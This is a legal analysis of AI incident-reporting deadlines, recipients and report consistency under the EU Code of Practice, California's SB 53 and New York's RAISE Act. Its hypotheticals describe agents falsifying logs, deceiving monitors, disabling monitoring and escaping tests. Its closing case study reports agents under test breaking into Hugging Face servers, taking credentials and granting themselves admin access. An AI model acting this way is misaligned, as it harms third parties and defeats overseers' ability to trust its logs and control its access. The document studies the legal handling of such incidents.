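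The word "or" joins the two triggers, but the deadline should run from whichever comes first. A developer could argue that it only has to meet one of the two deadlines, so that a report filed 72 hours after its lawyers' formal determination is on time even if its engineers had strong evidence a week earlier. But any company could then escape the reasonable-belief trigger by postponing the determination, and courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. The determination trigger would still matter when a company concludes on thin evidence that an incident has occurred.

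Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it supervises. The department's cybersecurity regulation gives those companies 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred. The legislature could have copied that rule for AI developers, but it added an earlier trigger, reasonable belief, which the cybersecurity regulation lacks.

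### Engineers, contractors and lawyers

All these triggers depend on what "the Signatories" or "a frontier developer" knows, but neither the Code nor the statutes specify who at the company must know it. An engineer may see the evidence days before the legal team does.

The argument for counting the engineer's knowledge comes from ordinary agency law. Because a company can know things only through people, the law generally attributes to it what its employees and agents learn in doing their jobs. California's Civil Code treats a principal as having notice of whatever its agent knows and ought, with ordinary care, to pass on. New York's courts apply a similar presumption. If only the legal team's knowledge counted, a company could delay every deadline by waiting to tell its lawyers.

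The argument for starting the deadline only when the facts reach someone senior is that many employees see fragments that mean little alone. A support agent who reads an angry email about a hospital visit has not meaningfully discovered a critical safety incident. New York's determination trigger also seems to require a decision, which only someone with authority can make for the company. SB 53's whistleblower rules suggest a sensible dividing line, since they specifically cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court could reasonably hold that the company knows what those employees know. But SB 53 does not apply this line to deadlines, so a developer that relies on it takes a risk.

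It is harder to say when a developer becomes aware of an incident if a contractor discovers it first. If a developer pays an outside firm to watch its network, detecting intrusions is the firm's job, and agency law would normally attribute the firm's knowledge of one to the developer. EU data protection practice is more lenient. The European Data Protection Board considers that a company becomes aware of a personal data breach at its contractor when the contractor informs it. The AI Office could adopt that approach for the Code, or it could treat the people who monitor a signatory's network as part of the signatory, even if a contractor employs them.

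These deadlines can start before a company has finished investigating. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion of causation is enough, and under the RAISE Act, what matters is the facts the company has, not what it has concluded from them. The best argument for allowing some time to investigate is that alerts are often false. The Data Protection Board accepts this for data breaches. It considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and allows a short investigation first. That approach would allow a weekend to check whether a file transfer was a scheduled backup, but not three weeks to find out how an intruder got in. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the duty under the Code as reporting what is known and recording what is missing.

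None of the triggers refers to what a developer *should* have known. US health privacy rules, by contrast, treat a breach as discovered on the day when reasonable diligence would have revealed it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no similar wording, which suggests that evidence nobody has looked at does not start a deadline. But a developer that avoids looking may break other duties. Signatories promise to monitor sources such as police reports, media reports and incident databases, and to fund the work properly. Large frontier developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and can be fined for not following their own framework.

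### The lengths

| Duty | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, initial report | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice, initial report | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Code of Practice, initial report | Death of a person | 10 days |
| Code of Practice, initial report | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
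| Code of Practice, intermediate report | Any serious incident that remains unresolved | At least every 4 weeks after the initial report |
| Code of Practice, final report | Any serious incident | 60 days after resolution |
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

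Most of the Code's time limits come from Article 73, which sets limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk systems. The Code's five-day limit for security breaches has no equivalent in Article 73. Article 73 also gives two days to report a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The Code has no such category, so a model provider would normally have 15 days to report the same event as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

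One event can fall into several categories, each with its own deadline. If an agent permanently erases a hospital's patient records and a patient suffers serious harm as a result, the developer has two days to report the loss of the records and 15 to report the injury. But the developer may not know within two days whether the records can be restored. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that a provider should submit an initial report even if it does not yet know whether a disruption is irreversible. The Code's wording is narrower, because "reasonable likelihood" applies to whether the model caused the disruption, not to whether the disruption is irreversible. A signatory would still be wise to follow the draft guidance, because if it waits and discovers on the fourth day that the backup is empty, it will already have missed the deadline.

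The Code allows for missing an initial deadline "in exceptional circumstances" but does not define them. A cyberattack that shuts down the developer's own systems would probably qualify, but a weekend or an absent manager probably would not, because the Code requires signatories to plan and fund their reporting process in advance.

For the final report, an incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" matter when weights are stolen, because nobody can reliably recall them once copies exist. Without that qualifier, the signatory might have to file an intermediate report every four weeks indefinitely. California and New York leave follow-up to the developer, which may file an amended report when it discovers more but has no deadline for doing so.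 The DFS office could change that by rule in New York.

The March 2026 amendment kept the 72-hour limit from New York's original bill and added the 24-hour duty, according to Cooley. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported that the limit was unchanged in November, when the state opened a portal for large developers to register.

### The 24-hour duty

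California and New York both give a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, after it discovers that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In New York, reasonable belief is enough to start the 72-hour deadline but not the 24-hour one. A developer could therefore argue that the more urgent duty requires firmer knowledge. But a court would probably be unsympathetic to a company that waited for certainty, because the disclosure is meant to prevent deaths.

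The duty also has a gap, because it applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred, and two of the four categories in the states' definition require a death or injury. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer finds messages in which they plan to use the model against a hospital the next morning. The danger is imminent, but nobody has been hurt, so on a literal reading there is no incident to disclose. A responsible company would call the police anyway. The duty works better when a first injury shows that others are in danger, or when a model's deception of its developer reveals a threat before anyone is hurt.

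It is also unclear whether the emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report. Both statutes make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour provision. The California Legislature's analysis describes the two as alternatives, with a 15-day deadline unless there is an imminent threat, in which case the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The argument for requiring both is stronger, because Cal OES and the DFS office must review critical safety incident reports and publish annual summaries of them, which they cannot do for incidents disclosed only to law enforcement. A developer should make the emergency disclosure and also file the ordinary report.

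### "Without undue delay" outside the Code

For a provider that has not signed the Code, the only time limit is "without undue delay", which depends more on the reason for a delay than on its length. The provider could fairly argue that the Code's schedule does not bind everyone, because legislators set numerical limits in Article 73 and chose not to for models. But "without undue delay" can also require a faster report than a fixed limit would. A provider that knows on the first day that its model has killed someone, and has nothing left to check, would struggle to justify waiting until the tenth day to report it.

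Signatories to the Code face a similar problem, because Commitment 9 repeats the phrase "without undue delay" and Measure 9.3 sets deadlines with the words "not later than". The AI Office could treat those deadlines as outer limits and object if a company always files on the last day, and the company could answer that it had met every deadline.

Other EU rules give a rough idea of how quickly companies can report. A business using a high-risk system must tell the system's provider about an incident "immediately", which the European Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. Since Article 55 does not use that word, it presumably allows somewhat longer. As the same guidance describes, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires essential and important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification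 within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Since water utilities can report within three days, an AI company that said it could not report a serious breach within a week would have to explain why it needs longer.

In practice, the provider needs a reason for each day it delays reporting. Suppose a company that has not signed the Code learns on a Monday that its agent has destroyed a port's cargo records, and confirms on Tuesday that no backup exists. It then spends nine days finding out why the agent did it before reporting the loss. The cause is useful to the AI Office, but the company could have reported the loss without it. A short notice on Wednesday, followed by the explanation when it was ready, would have been much easier to defend. Even signatories do not have to include a root cause analysis in their initial report.

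### Counting days and hours

The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71 of the Council of 3 June 1971* (1971) sets the EU's general rules for counting time. A period of days starts at midnight after the day of the event, and weekends and holidays count. If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the period runs to the end of the next working day. Any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. For periods in hours, the hour of the event does not count, and the deadline is not extended if it falls on a weekend.

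The 1971 rules apply to acts of the Council or the Commission. The Council adopted the AI Act jointly with the European Parliament, and EU lawyers generally apply the 1971 rules to such joint acts, so the rules should govern the deadlines in Article 73. The periods for model providers are in the Code, which independent experts drafted and companies sign voluntarily. The Code is not an act of the Council or the Commission in the ordinary sense, and Measure 9.3 does not refer to the 1971 rules.

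A signatory could still apply the 1971 rules by analogy, as the EU's standard way of counting time. Better Regulation's *Article 29 Beginning of time periods and definition of working day* (2023) reproduces an EU text on data protection procedure that expressly applies those rules to deadlines that supervisory authorities set. This supports the analogy by showing the rules in use beyond deadlines that legislators fixed themselves. However, the text's drafters thought it necessary to mention the rules and the Code's drafters did not, which weakens the analogy.

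The choice between a plain count and the 1971 rules matters most for the two-day deadline. If a signatory becomes aware on Friday 15 January 2027 that its model has irreversibly disrupted a power network, a plain count ends on Sunday 17 January. The 1971 rules would extend the deadline to the end of Tuesday 19 January, because the period must include two working days. Those rules go by the holidays of the institution that receives the report. The Commission normally closes between Christmas and New Year, so a signatory that learned of the disruption on 23 December could wait until January to report it, which would be absurd. It is safer to file by the plain-count deadline.

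California has a simpler general rule for counting time, which applies to periods in any state statute. It excludes the first day and includes the last. If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or holiday, the deadline moves to the next day that is none of these. A developer can rely on this extension for the 15-day report, but not for the 24-hour disclosure, because waiting until Monday would defeat that disclosure's purpose.

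New York's General Construction Law also extends periods that end on a weekend or public holiday, but only when the period is "computed from a certain day". The RAISE Act's 72 hours run from a specific time. The better view is that nights and weekends count, because legislators choose hours when they want that result, though a developer could argue that 72 hours is just another way of writing three days. A developer that learns the facts at 16:40 on Friday 15 January 2027 should therefore file by 16:40 on Monday 18 January, even though that Monday is Martin Luther King Jr. Day.

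Time zones can also shorten a deadline by several hours. The Code does not specify which time zone determines when the last day ends, and midnight in Brussels is 15:00 in San Francisco for most of the year. If a Californian company files at 17:00 on its last day, it is already the next day at the AI Office in Brussels.

### A theft of weights, date by date

This hypothetical case is set in January 2027, just after New York's law takes effect. The developer is in San Francisco, has signed the Code, and accepts the AI Office's view that a theft of weights is reportable even if it injures nobody. All times are local.

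- *Friday 8 January, 21:00.* An intruder copies the model's weights to an outside server.
- *Saturday 9 January, 14:00.* A contractor who monitors the company's network notices the transfer and opens a ticket.
- *Monday 11 January, 10:00.* The security team confirms that the weights have left the company.
- *Wednesday 20 January, 11:00.* An investigator traces an injury to the theft. Six days earlier, someone had used the stolen model to tamper with a clinic's infusion pump, and a patient needed emergency surgery.
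- *Friday 22 January, 17:00.* The company's lawyers conclude that this is a critical safety incident.

The table gives each deadline under an early and a late reading of its trigger. The last row applies only if the evidence found on Wednesday 20 January also shows that more patients are in immediate danger.

| Report | Early reading | Late reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office: security breach, 5 days | Thursday 14 January, from the contractor's discovery | Saturday 16 January, from the security team's confirmation (Monday 18 January under the 1971 rules) |
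| AI Office: serious harm to health, 15 days | Sunday 24 January, from the contractor's discovery (Monday 25 January under the 1971 rules) | Thursday 4 February, from the tracing of the injury |
| Cal OES, 15 days | Monday 25 January, from the contractor's discovery, after the weekend extension | Monday 8 February, from the lawyers' conclusion, after the weekend extension |
| DFS office, 72 hours | Saturday 23 January, 11:00, from the tracing of the injury | Monday 25 January, 17:00, from the lawyers' conclusion |
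| Emergency disclosure in both states, 24 hours | Thursday 21 January, 11:00, from the tracing of the injury | Saturday 23 January, 17:00, from the lawyers' conclusion |

For the first eleven days, the company has a deadline only in the EU, because it does not know of any injury that would start a state deadline. The EU deadline passes on 18 January at the latest. Two days later the investigator finds the injury, and New York's deadline becomes the most urgent, unless more patients are in danger, in which case the 24-hour duty comes first. If the security team had learned of an injury when it confirmed the theft on Monday 11 January, the New York report would have been due at 10:00 on Thursday 14 January. Even on the early reading, the EU report would have been due five hours later, at midnight in Brussels.

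Some dates in the table are much easier to defend than others. California's early date assumes the contractor discovered a critical safety incident on 9 January, five days before the patient was hurt. The most natural starting point is Wednesday 20 January, when the company knew about both the theft and the injury, which makes the deadline Thursday 4 February. New York's late date ignores the reasonable-belief trigger, even though the investigator had the essential facts on Wednesday. The company should plan to file in New York by 11:00 on Saturday.

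The early reading of the EU's deadline for harm to health has a similar flaw. Suppose the patient dies on Saturday 23 January and the company hears of it the same day. Ten days from then is Tuesday 2 February, but ten days from the contractor's discovery would be 19 January, four days before the death. The deadline for a particular harm must therefore run from when the company learns of its model's involvement in that harm, even if it has known about the theft for weeks.

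The later EU deadlines also depend on more than the date of the first report. If the company files that report on Thursday 14 January, its first intermediate report is due by Thursday 11 February, but the injury has a separate deadline of 4 February, so the company should send the update by then. If it adopts its last corrective measure on Friday 26 February, the final report is due by Tuesday 27 April.

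## Who receives the reports and how to keep them consistent

By early February, the developer in that example has reported a single theft to offices in Brussels, Sacramento and New York, using different forms at different stages of its investigation. Each office can pass its report to other authorities, and a court may later compare them all. The developer therefore has to make sure that its answers on the different forms are compatible.

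### The three channels

Providers send their EU reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act does not specify when a national authority should receive one. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* omits "as appropriate" and describes both as recipients. If a chatbot's advice leads to a death in Lyon, copying the French authority is an easy precaution. A report about a theft from servers in California has no obvious national recipient.

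The Commission issued its November 2025 template for these reports in PDF and Word, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). act legal points out that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so the company should write the status and date at the top. Several similar incidents can share one report if the company meets the deadline for the earliest. The Commission's earlier template for high-risk systems has a similar name, so staff should save the right file in advance.

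Cal OES takes incident reports through a secure online portal. Large frontier developers use the same portal to submit periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a discovery inside the company could appear in either filing. If the discovery meets the severity test, the company must file an incident report by the 15-day deadline, even if it plans to describe the discovery in its next quarterly summary.

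New York's reporting channel is the least developed. The DFS office is formally called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Its registration portal has been open since 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, which doesn't mention a form for incident reports.

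The law requires the office to set up a reporting mechanism, but developers must report even if none exists. If a company learns of an incident on 2 January and finds no form, it should send the required information to the office in writing and keep proof of when it was sent. Smaller frontier developers should ask the office how to file before they have anything to report, because they do not have to register and may have no account on the portal.

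### Emergency warnings and reports from the public

Both state statutes direct the 24-hour warning to "an authority" that suits the nature of the incident, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Neither names the state's own reporting office as the recipient. The right recipient depends on the danger and where it is. If someone is using a stolen model to tamper with infusion pumps at a hospital in Denver, the Denver police are a better choice than any office in California. A planned release of a pathogen would be a matter for the FBI. Cal OES may count as a public safety agency, but a company should not assume that somebody will read a portal submission at night.

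One warning can satisfy both states if it reaches a suitable authority in time. Neither statute prescribes the warning's contents, so a phone call should be enough, though a written follow-up helps prove what the company disclosed and when. The 24-hour provision ends with the words "and as required by law", which probably means that the developer must also follow any other law that governs whom it tells. A developer could argue that it must warn an authority only when another law already requires it to, but that reading would leave the provision with almost no effect.

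Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES through its portal, and the DFS office must also give them a way to report. Neither office has to review these reports. Employees can go to California's Attorney General instead, and Spangler reports that New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers in September 2026. The state may therefore already have an account of an incident from a hospital, a customer or one of the developer's own engineers when the developer's report arrives.

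### What each report must contain

California and New York ask for the same four things. For California, Mayer Brown (2025) lists them as the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. US federal courts use the phrase "short and plain statement" for the complaint that opens a lawsuit, which must give notice of a claim but need not prove it.

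The Code asks for nine items. A signatory must supply seven of them in its initial report, to the best of its knowledge, and can leave the root cause and any related patterns for later.

| Information | Code of Practice | California and New York | Write once or separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Start and end, or best approximations | Date of the incident | Once, with a label for each date |
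| Harm and victims | Yes | No separate field, but often part of the reasons | Once |
| Events | Full chain, direct and indirect | Short, plain description | Once, in a long and a short version |
| Model involved | Yes | No separate field | Once |
| Evidence of the model's involvement | Description of the available material | No | Once, for the EU |
| Response, taken or planned | Yes | No | Once, for the EU |
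| Recommendations to authorities | Yes | No | Separately for each authority |
| Root cause | Yes, after the initial report | No | Once, for the EU |
| Related patterns, including near misses | Yes, after the initial report | No | Once, for the EU |
| Why the event qualifies | No separate field | Yes | Separately: a legal answer, which the two states can largely share |
| Internal use of the model | No separate field | Yes | Separately: a legal answer, which the two states can share |

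Even the incident date can differ between reports. In the earlier example, an intruder copied the weights on 8 January, and someone used them to injure a patient on 14 January. The report to the AI Office would date the security breach from 8 January. The theft became reportable to the states only because of the injury, so the date on their forms is arguably 14 January. Both dates are correct, but someone comparing the forms would suspect a mistake. The company can prevent this by giving both dates in every report and explaining what happened on each.

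In reports to California and New York, the company should explain the legal basis for treating the event as reportable by naming the category and giving the facts that satisfy each part of it. Both states can usually receive the same explanation, since their definitions match. The New York version may need more cautious wording if the company files it on a reasonable belief, before it has confirmed the facts. The EU form has no field for this explanation, but someone still has to classify the event because the type of harm determines the deadline.

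Neither state law defines internal use. An agent that does research for the developer's own staff is clearly in internal use. A model that breaks out of a test is a less clear case, because the developer was evaluating the model and not relying on it for work. The question on the forms is only whether the incident was "associated with" internal use, so answering yes and describing the test is safer.

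A developer should usually send the states a shorter version of the account it gives the AI Office, provided that the cuts do not change what a reader would conclude. For example, if the developer tells the AI Office that an agent disabled its monitoring, it cannot tell a state that there was a "logging outage". Sending the states the full chain of events would make the accounts match and prevent anyone from mistaking brevity for concealment, but the developer would have to be able to defend every additional sentence, and the state could pass the whole report on.

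### When honest reports disagree

Suppose that a research agent inside the developer falsifies its logs and breaks into an outside company's servers. Staff discover this at 10:00 on Tuesday 2 February 2027. The lawyers conclude that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, so the states must receive reports, and that the break-in is serious enough to report to the AI Office. The company then makes four statements, all on time and all by people who believe them:

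- *Thursday 4 February, report to New York.* The agent entered one server and copied nothing.
- *Friday 5 February, company blog.* The break-in affected no customer data, and the model never posed a risk to the public.
- *Saturday 6 February, report to the AI Office.* The agent entered three servers and copied a file of customers' names.
- *Tuesday 16 February, report to California.* The agent entered three servers and copied the names. It reached the internet because a contractor had misconfigured a firewall.

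The California and EU reports are consistent because both can be true. Only the later one gives a cause, which the company found in the ten days between the two reports.

The New York and EU reports contradict each other. If the first report had said that *by 09:00 on Thursday* staff had found evidence of access to one server and none of copying, it would have remained true after they found more. This is an honest mistake, and the company should correct it. Only the Code makes updates compulsory, but a company that updates its account in the EU and not in New York will struggle to explain why.

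The blog post is the most serious problem. Its sentence about customer data presented a guess as fact, and the guess was wrong. Its claim that there had never been any danger contradicts the company's reports to California and New York, because the event was reportable there only if the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The company could truthfully have written that it knew of no injuries.

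Unlike people who fill in legal forms, people who write public posts want to reassure customers and use words in their everyday sense. An engineer might write that an agent "got out of our control" when it ignored an instruction to stop. If anyone was hurt, that phrase is close to the states' loss-of-control category, and the Attorney General could quote it against a company that had decided not to report.

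Reports that give an incident different legal labels are much less of a problem than reports that give different facts. After the chatbot's fatal advice about heart medicine, the developer can report a serious incident under EU law and conclude that there was no critical safety incident under California law. These conclusions are consistent because the two laws define the incidents they cover differently. The company should avoid unqualified statements such as "this was not a serious incident", because a reader cannot tell which law the company means.

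**Different labels in the two states.** California and New York define a critical safety incident the same way, so a company could hardly apply the label in one state and deny it in the other on the same facts. But what the company knows may change between the two deadlines. Suppose it finds logs that appear falsified and reports them to New York on the third day because it reasonably believes that the agent deceived its monitors. On the tenth day, engineers find that a storage fault, not the agent, corrupted the logs. The company then has nothing to report in California. It should still send New York an amended report, because otherwise the state's records will describe a deception that never happened.

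### The bans on false statements

Both state laws prohibit a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about its compliance with its own safety framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. These bans cover blog posts, interviews and documents published with a new model as well as incident reports, and large developers face the same maximum penalties for breaking them as for failing to report an incident.

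Each law exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption should protect the New York report in the example, since the company told the state what its staff believed after two days of work. The blog post is harder to defend because it ruled out any effect on customer data while engineers were still searching the servers. Its writer may have been sincere, but the claim was hardly reasonable at that point. The company's position would be worse if those engineers already doubted the claim and nobody had asked them.

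The bans are narrow because the laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. An incorrect number of servers may not be a statement about catastrophic risk. A false denial that an agent deceived its monitors probably is, because it concerns the risk and the controls against it. Other laws cover some of the remaining cases. In New York, it is a crime to file a written statement with a public office knowing that it is false. In the EU, a seriously misleading incident report would arguably breach Article 55, because the provider would not have reported the "relevant information".

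*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is a fair concern about voluntary statements. A lawyer choosing between a candid blog post and silence will often prefer silence, and the good-faith exception only partly helps, because the company may have to prove in court that it applies. The objection is weaker for incident reports, because a company that is required to file one cannot avoid the risk of a false report by staying silent.

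### Who else may read a report

Both state laws, as set out by Counsel Stack and the New York State Senate, exempt incident reports submitted to Cal OES or the DFS office from ordinary public-records requests. The wording of these exemptions does not cover a 24-hour warning to a city police department. To keep that warning confidential, the company would have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for police investigations, so it should write the warning knowing that it could become public.

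In the EU, Article 55(3) places reports under the Act's confidentiality rules in Article 78, which require the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets. Article 78 still allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, and lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement.

The two states differ more on sharing than on anything else about the reports:

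| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Possible recipients | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities, at the office's discretion |
| Attorney General | May also pass reports on | The office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General |
| Trade secrets, security and public safety | Officials "shall strongly consider" the risks | The office "may consider" the risks |
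| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

New York's wording on sharing reports is broad enough to cover other states and perhaps foreign regulators. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share these reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. If New York adopted the idea, a developer's 72-hour report could reach officials in a state that has never asked the company for one.

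Wider sharing would help authorities notice when the same fault occurs in several places, but it would weaken confidentiality. Under New York's law, a report stays exempt from the state's freedom of information law after the office passes it on. That exemption doesn't bind federal agencies or other states, which must follow their own records laws. Those laws usually protect trade secrets, but it is less certain how well they would protect an embarrassing description of an incident.

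The New York office must consider sending reports to the Attorney General, who can sue the company. Attorney General James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, led by Cristy Phillips, and the unit is hiring, according to EconoTimes. A developer should assume that the unit's lawyers will compare its report with its blog.

The annual summaries must be anonymous and aggregated, but there are few frontier developers and there may be few incidents. If California's first summary mentioned one case of an agent deceiving its developer, and a company had blogged about such a case, readers would easily connect the two.

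Trade secrets are easy to protect in the state reports, because a company can give the four short answers they require without revealing how its model works. The state provisions that let companies redact trade secrets apply to published documents, so they don't clearly allow a company to leave information out of an incident report. The EU's final report is more sensitive because its root cause analysis must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Together, these details could show someone how to repeat the attack. The Code requires more detail for more severe incidents, so in a serious case the company should mark confidential passages and ask the AI Office how to send them securely.

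### Legal privilege and record keeping

In the United States, attorney–client privilege generally protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers when it seeks legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A lawyer's memorandum on whether an event is a critical safety incident should be privileged, but attaching server logs to it does not make the logs privileged.

The company can lose the privilege by giving the memorandum to a government. Most US courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to one authority can no longer withhold it from opponents in private lawsuits. The company should therefore write the "reasons" field without pasting in the lawyers' analysis, which probably discusses weak points in the company's position that the form does not require.

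Technical investigations are harder to protect. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing the bank. The bank's outside lawyers had directed the work, but the court concluded that the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. A plaintiff could make the same argument about the root cause analysis that the Code requires, because the company must produce it whether or not anybody sues. The company can ask for separate legal advice on the findings, but it should expect to disclose the technical account.

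In competition cases, EU courts extend legal privilege to a company's communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not to those with its own in-house lawyers. If the Commission followed that rule under the AI Act, it could demand an in-house lawyer's memorandum from San Francisco that a California court would protect. An American company may therefore want advice on the hardest questions from an outside European firm.

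Under the Code, a signatory must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. If an incident occurs on 8 January 2027 and the company finishes its root cause analysis on 20 April, it must keep the analysis until at least 20 April 2032 and logs from before the incident until at least 8 January 2032. Neither California nor New York sets a retention period for the records behind an incident report. The five-year rule in the New York State Senate's text covers material that a company redacts from documents it publishes. US courts still expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, which may mean keeping records for longer than five years.

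It helps to keep a copy of each report, not just the final version, with the evidence its writers had at the time. To use the good-faith exception, a company may have to show what it knew at a particular hour, and these records would show that better than a witness's memory two years later.

### What the no-admission statement is worth in a US court

The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to data-breach notification under EU privacy law, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Under the Code, a signatory can tell the AI Office about a suspected link to a death without conceding that it broke the law. The office can still investigate what the report describes.

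The Code's disclaimer gives very little protection in an American lawsuit, because the Code is a voluntary European document and cannot change US rules of evidence. Under those rules, a party's own statement is generally admissible against it if relevant, even if the party never accepted blame. Suppose the developer tells the AI Office that, two weeks before a man died, its chatbot advised him to stop taking his medicine. His family could offer that sentence in a California court as evidence of what the chatbot wrote. The disclaimer would not stop them, because they would not need to call the report an admission of wrongdoing.

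The disclaimer might help the company answer a different argument. If the family claimed that the company must have been at fault because it filed a report, the company could reply that the Code requires a report on reasonable suspicion and that filing one concedes nothing. A judge would probably find that persuasive, though mainly because reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, with or without a disclaimer. The company could make the same point about its New York report, which may also rest on a belief that later proves wrong.

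The family would first have to get the report, and the confidentiality rules would not necessarily stop them. An exemption from public-records requests limits what an agency gives to the public, but it does not by itself prevent a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. For the EU report, the company could ask the court to respect the Commission's interest in confidentiality. This worked in 2007, when a federal court in California refused to order a company to disclose its communications with the Commission in a cartel case. But the Commission's cartel investigations depend on voluntary confessions, while incident reports are compulsory, so a court might give secrecy less weight here. Even if the company won, the family could still ask for the chatbot's logs.

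Under another rule of evidence, US courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove negligence by showing that a company made its product safer after an incident. The family could not normally use the developer's new filter for medical advice to prove that the developer had been negligent. California does not apply this protection to strict product liability claims, and many courts refuse to extend it to the investigation that led to the change. The "response" field in an EU report is therefore less likely to be admitted as evidence against the developer than the root cause analysis.

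Federal law bars the use of a railroad's required accident report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident it describes. Legislators could have put a similar rule for AI incidents in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but they didn't. The RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible, and private individuals can't sue under the act itself. But it leaves other legal claims intact, so the family could still sue for negligence.

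Developers can best protect themselves by wording reports carefully. A developer could write, "The log shows that the model told the user he could stop taking the medicine; we do not yet know whether he followed the advice." This gives the AI Office the facts it needs and remains accurate whatever the investigation finds. "Our model caused a death" claims more than the evidence supports, and adding a disclaimer would not keep that statement from a jury.

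## How the incidents of 2026 were reported

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. OpenAI's agents also took over an abandoned German website, and outside researchers accused the agents of attacking a public software registry. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone, and the known damage is far below a billion dollars, so they are the kind of incident on which the EU and state reporting criteria differ most.

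### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it had removed some of their usual safeguards for the test. Two models took part in the break-in, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. In an update to its first disclosure a week later, OpenAI (2026) said that the other model, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model it never intended to release.

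The company learned of the problem in stages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

- *Late May.* A team inside OpenAI sees an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents.
- *5 July.* The security team opens an incident after heavy activity by agents has shut down an internal service. It later rebuilds the service, and testing resumes.
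- *11 and 12 July.* Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and collect credentials.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- *19 July.* A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity.
- *20 July.* OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face.
- *21 July.* OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The models also entered four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said it would notify the owners of such services directly. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

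The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to alert the authorities, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI later reported the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv and to Bastians and Herbosch. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. That article is on a site that reposts news, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, OpenAI informed the Commission by 21 July, a day after the company linked its agents to the break-in. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on Saturday 25 July.

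The deadline could conceivably have been earlier. By 26 June, agents had given themselves administrator-level access to one of OpenAI's internal services. If this was already a serious cybersecurity breach, and if what the security team knew on 5 July made OpenAI "aware" of its models' part in it, the report would have been due on 10 July, the day before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

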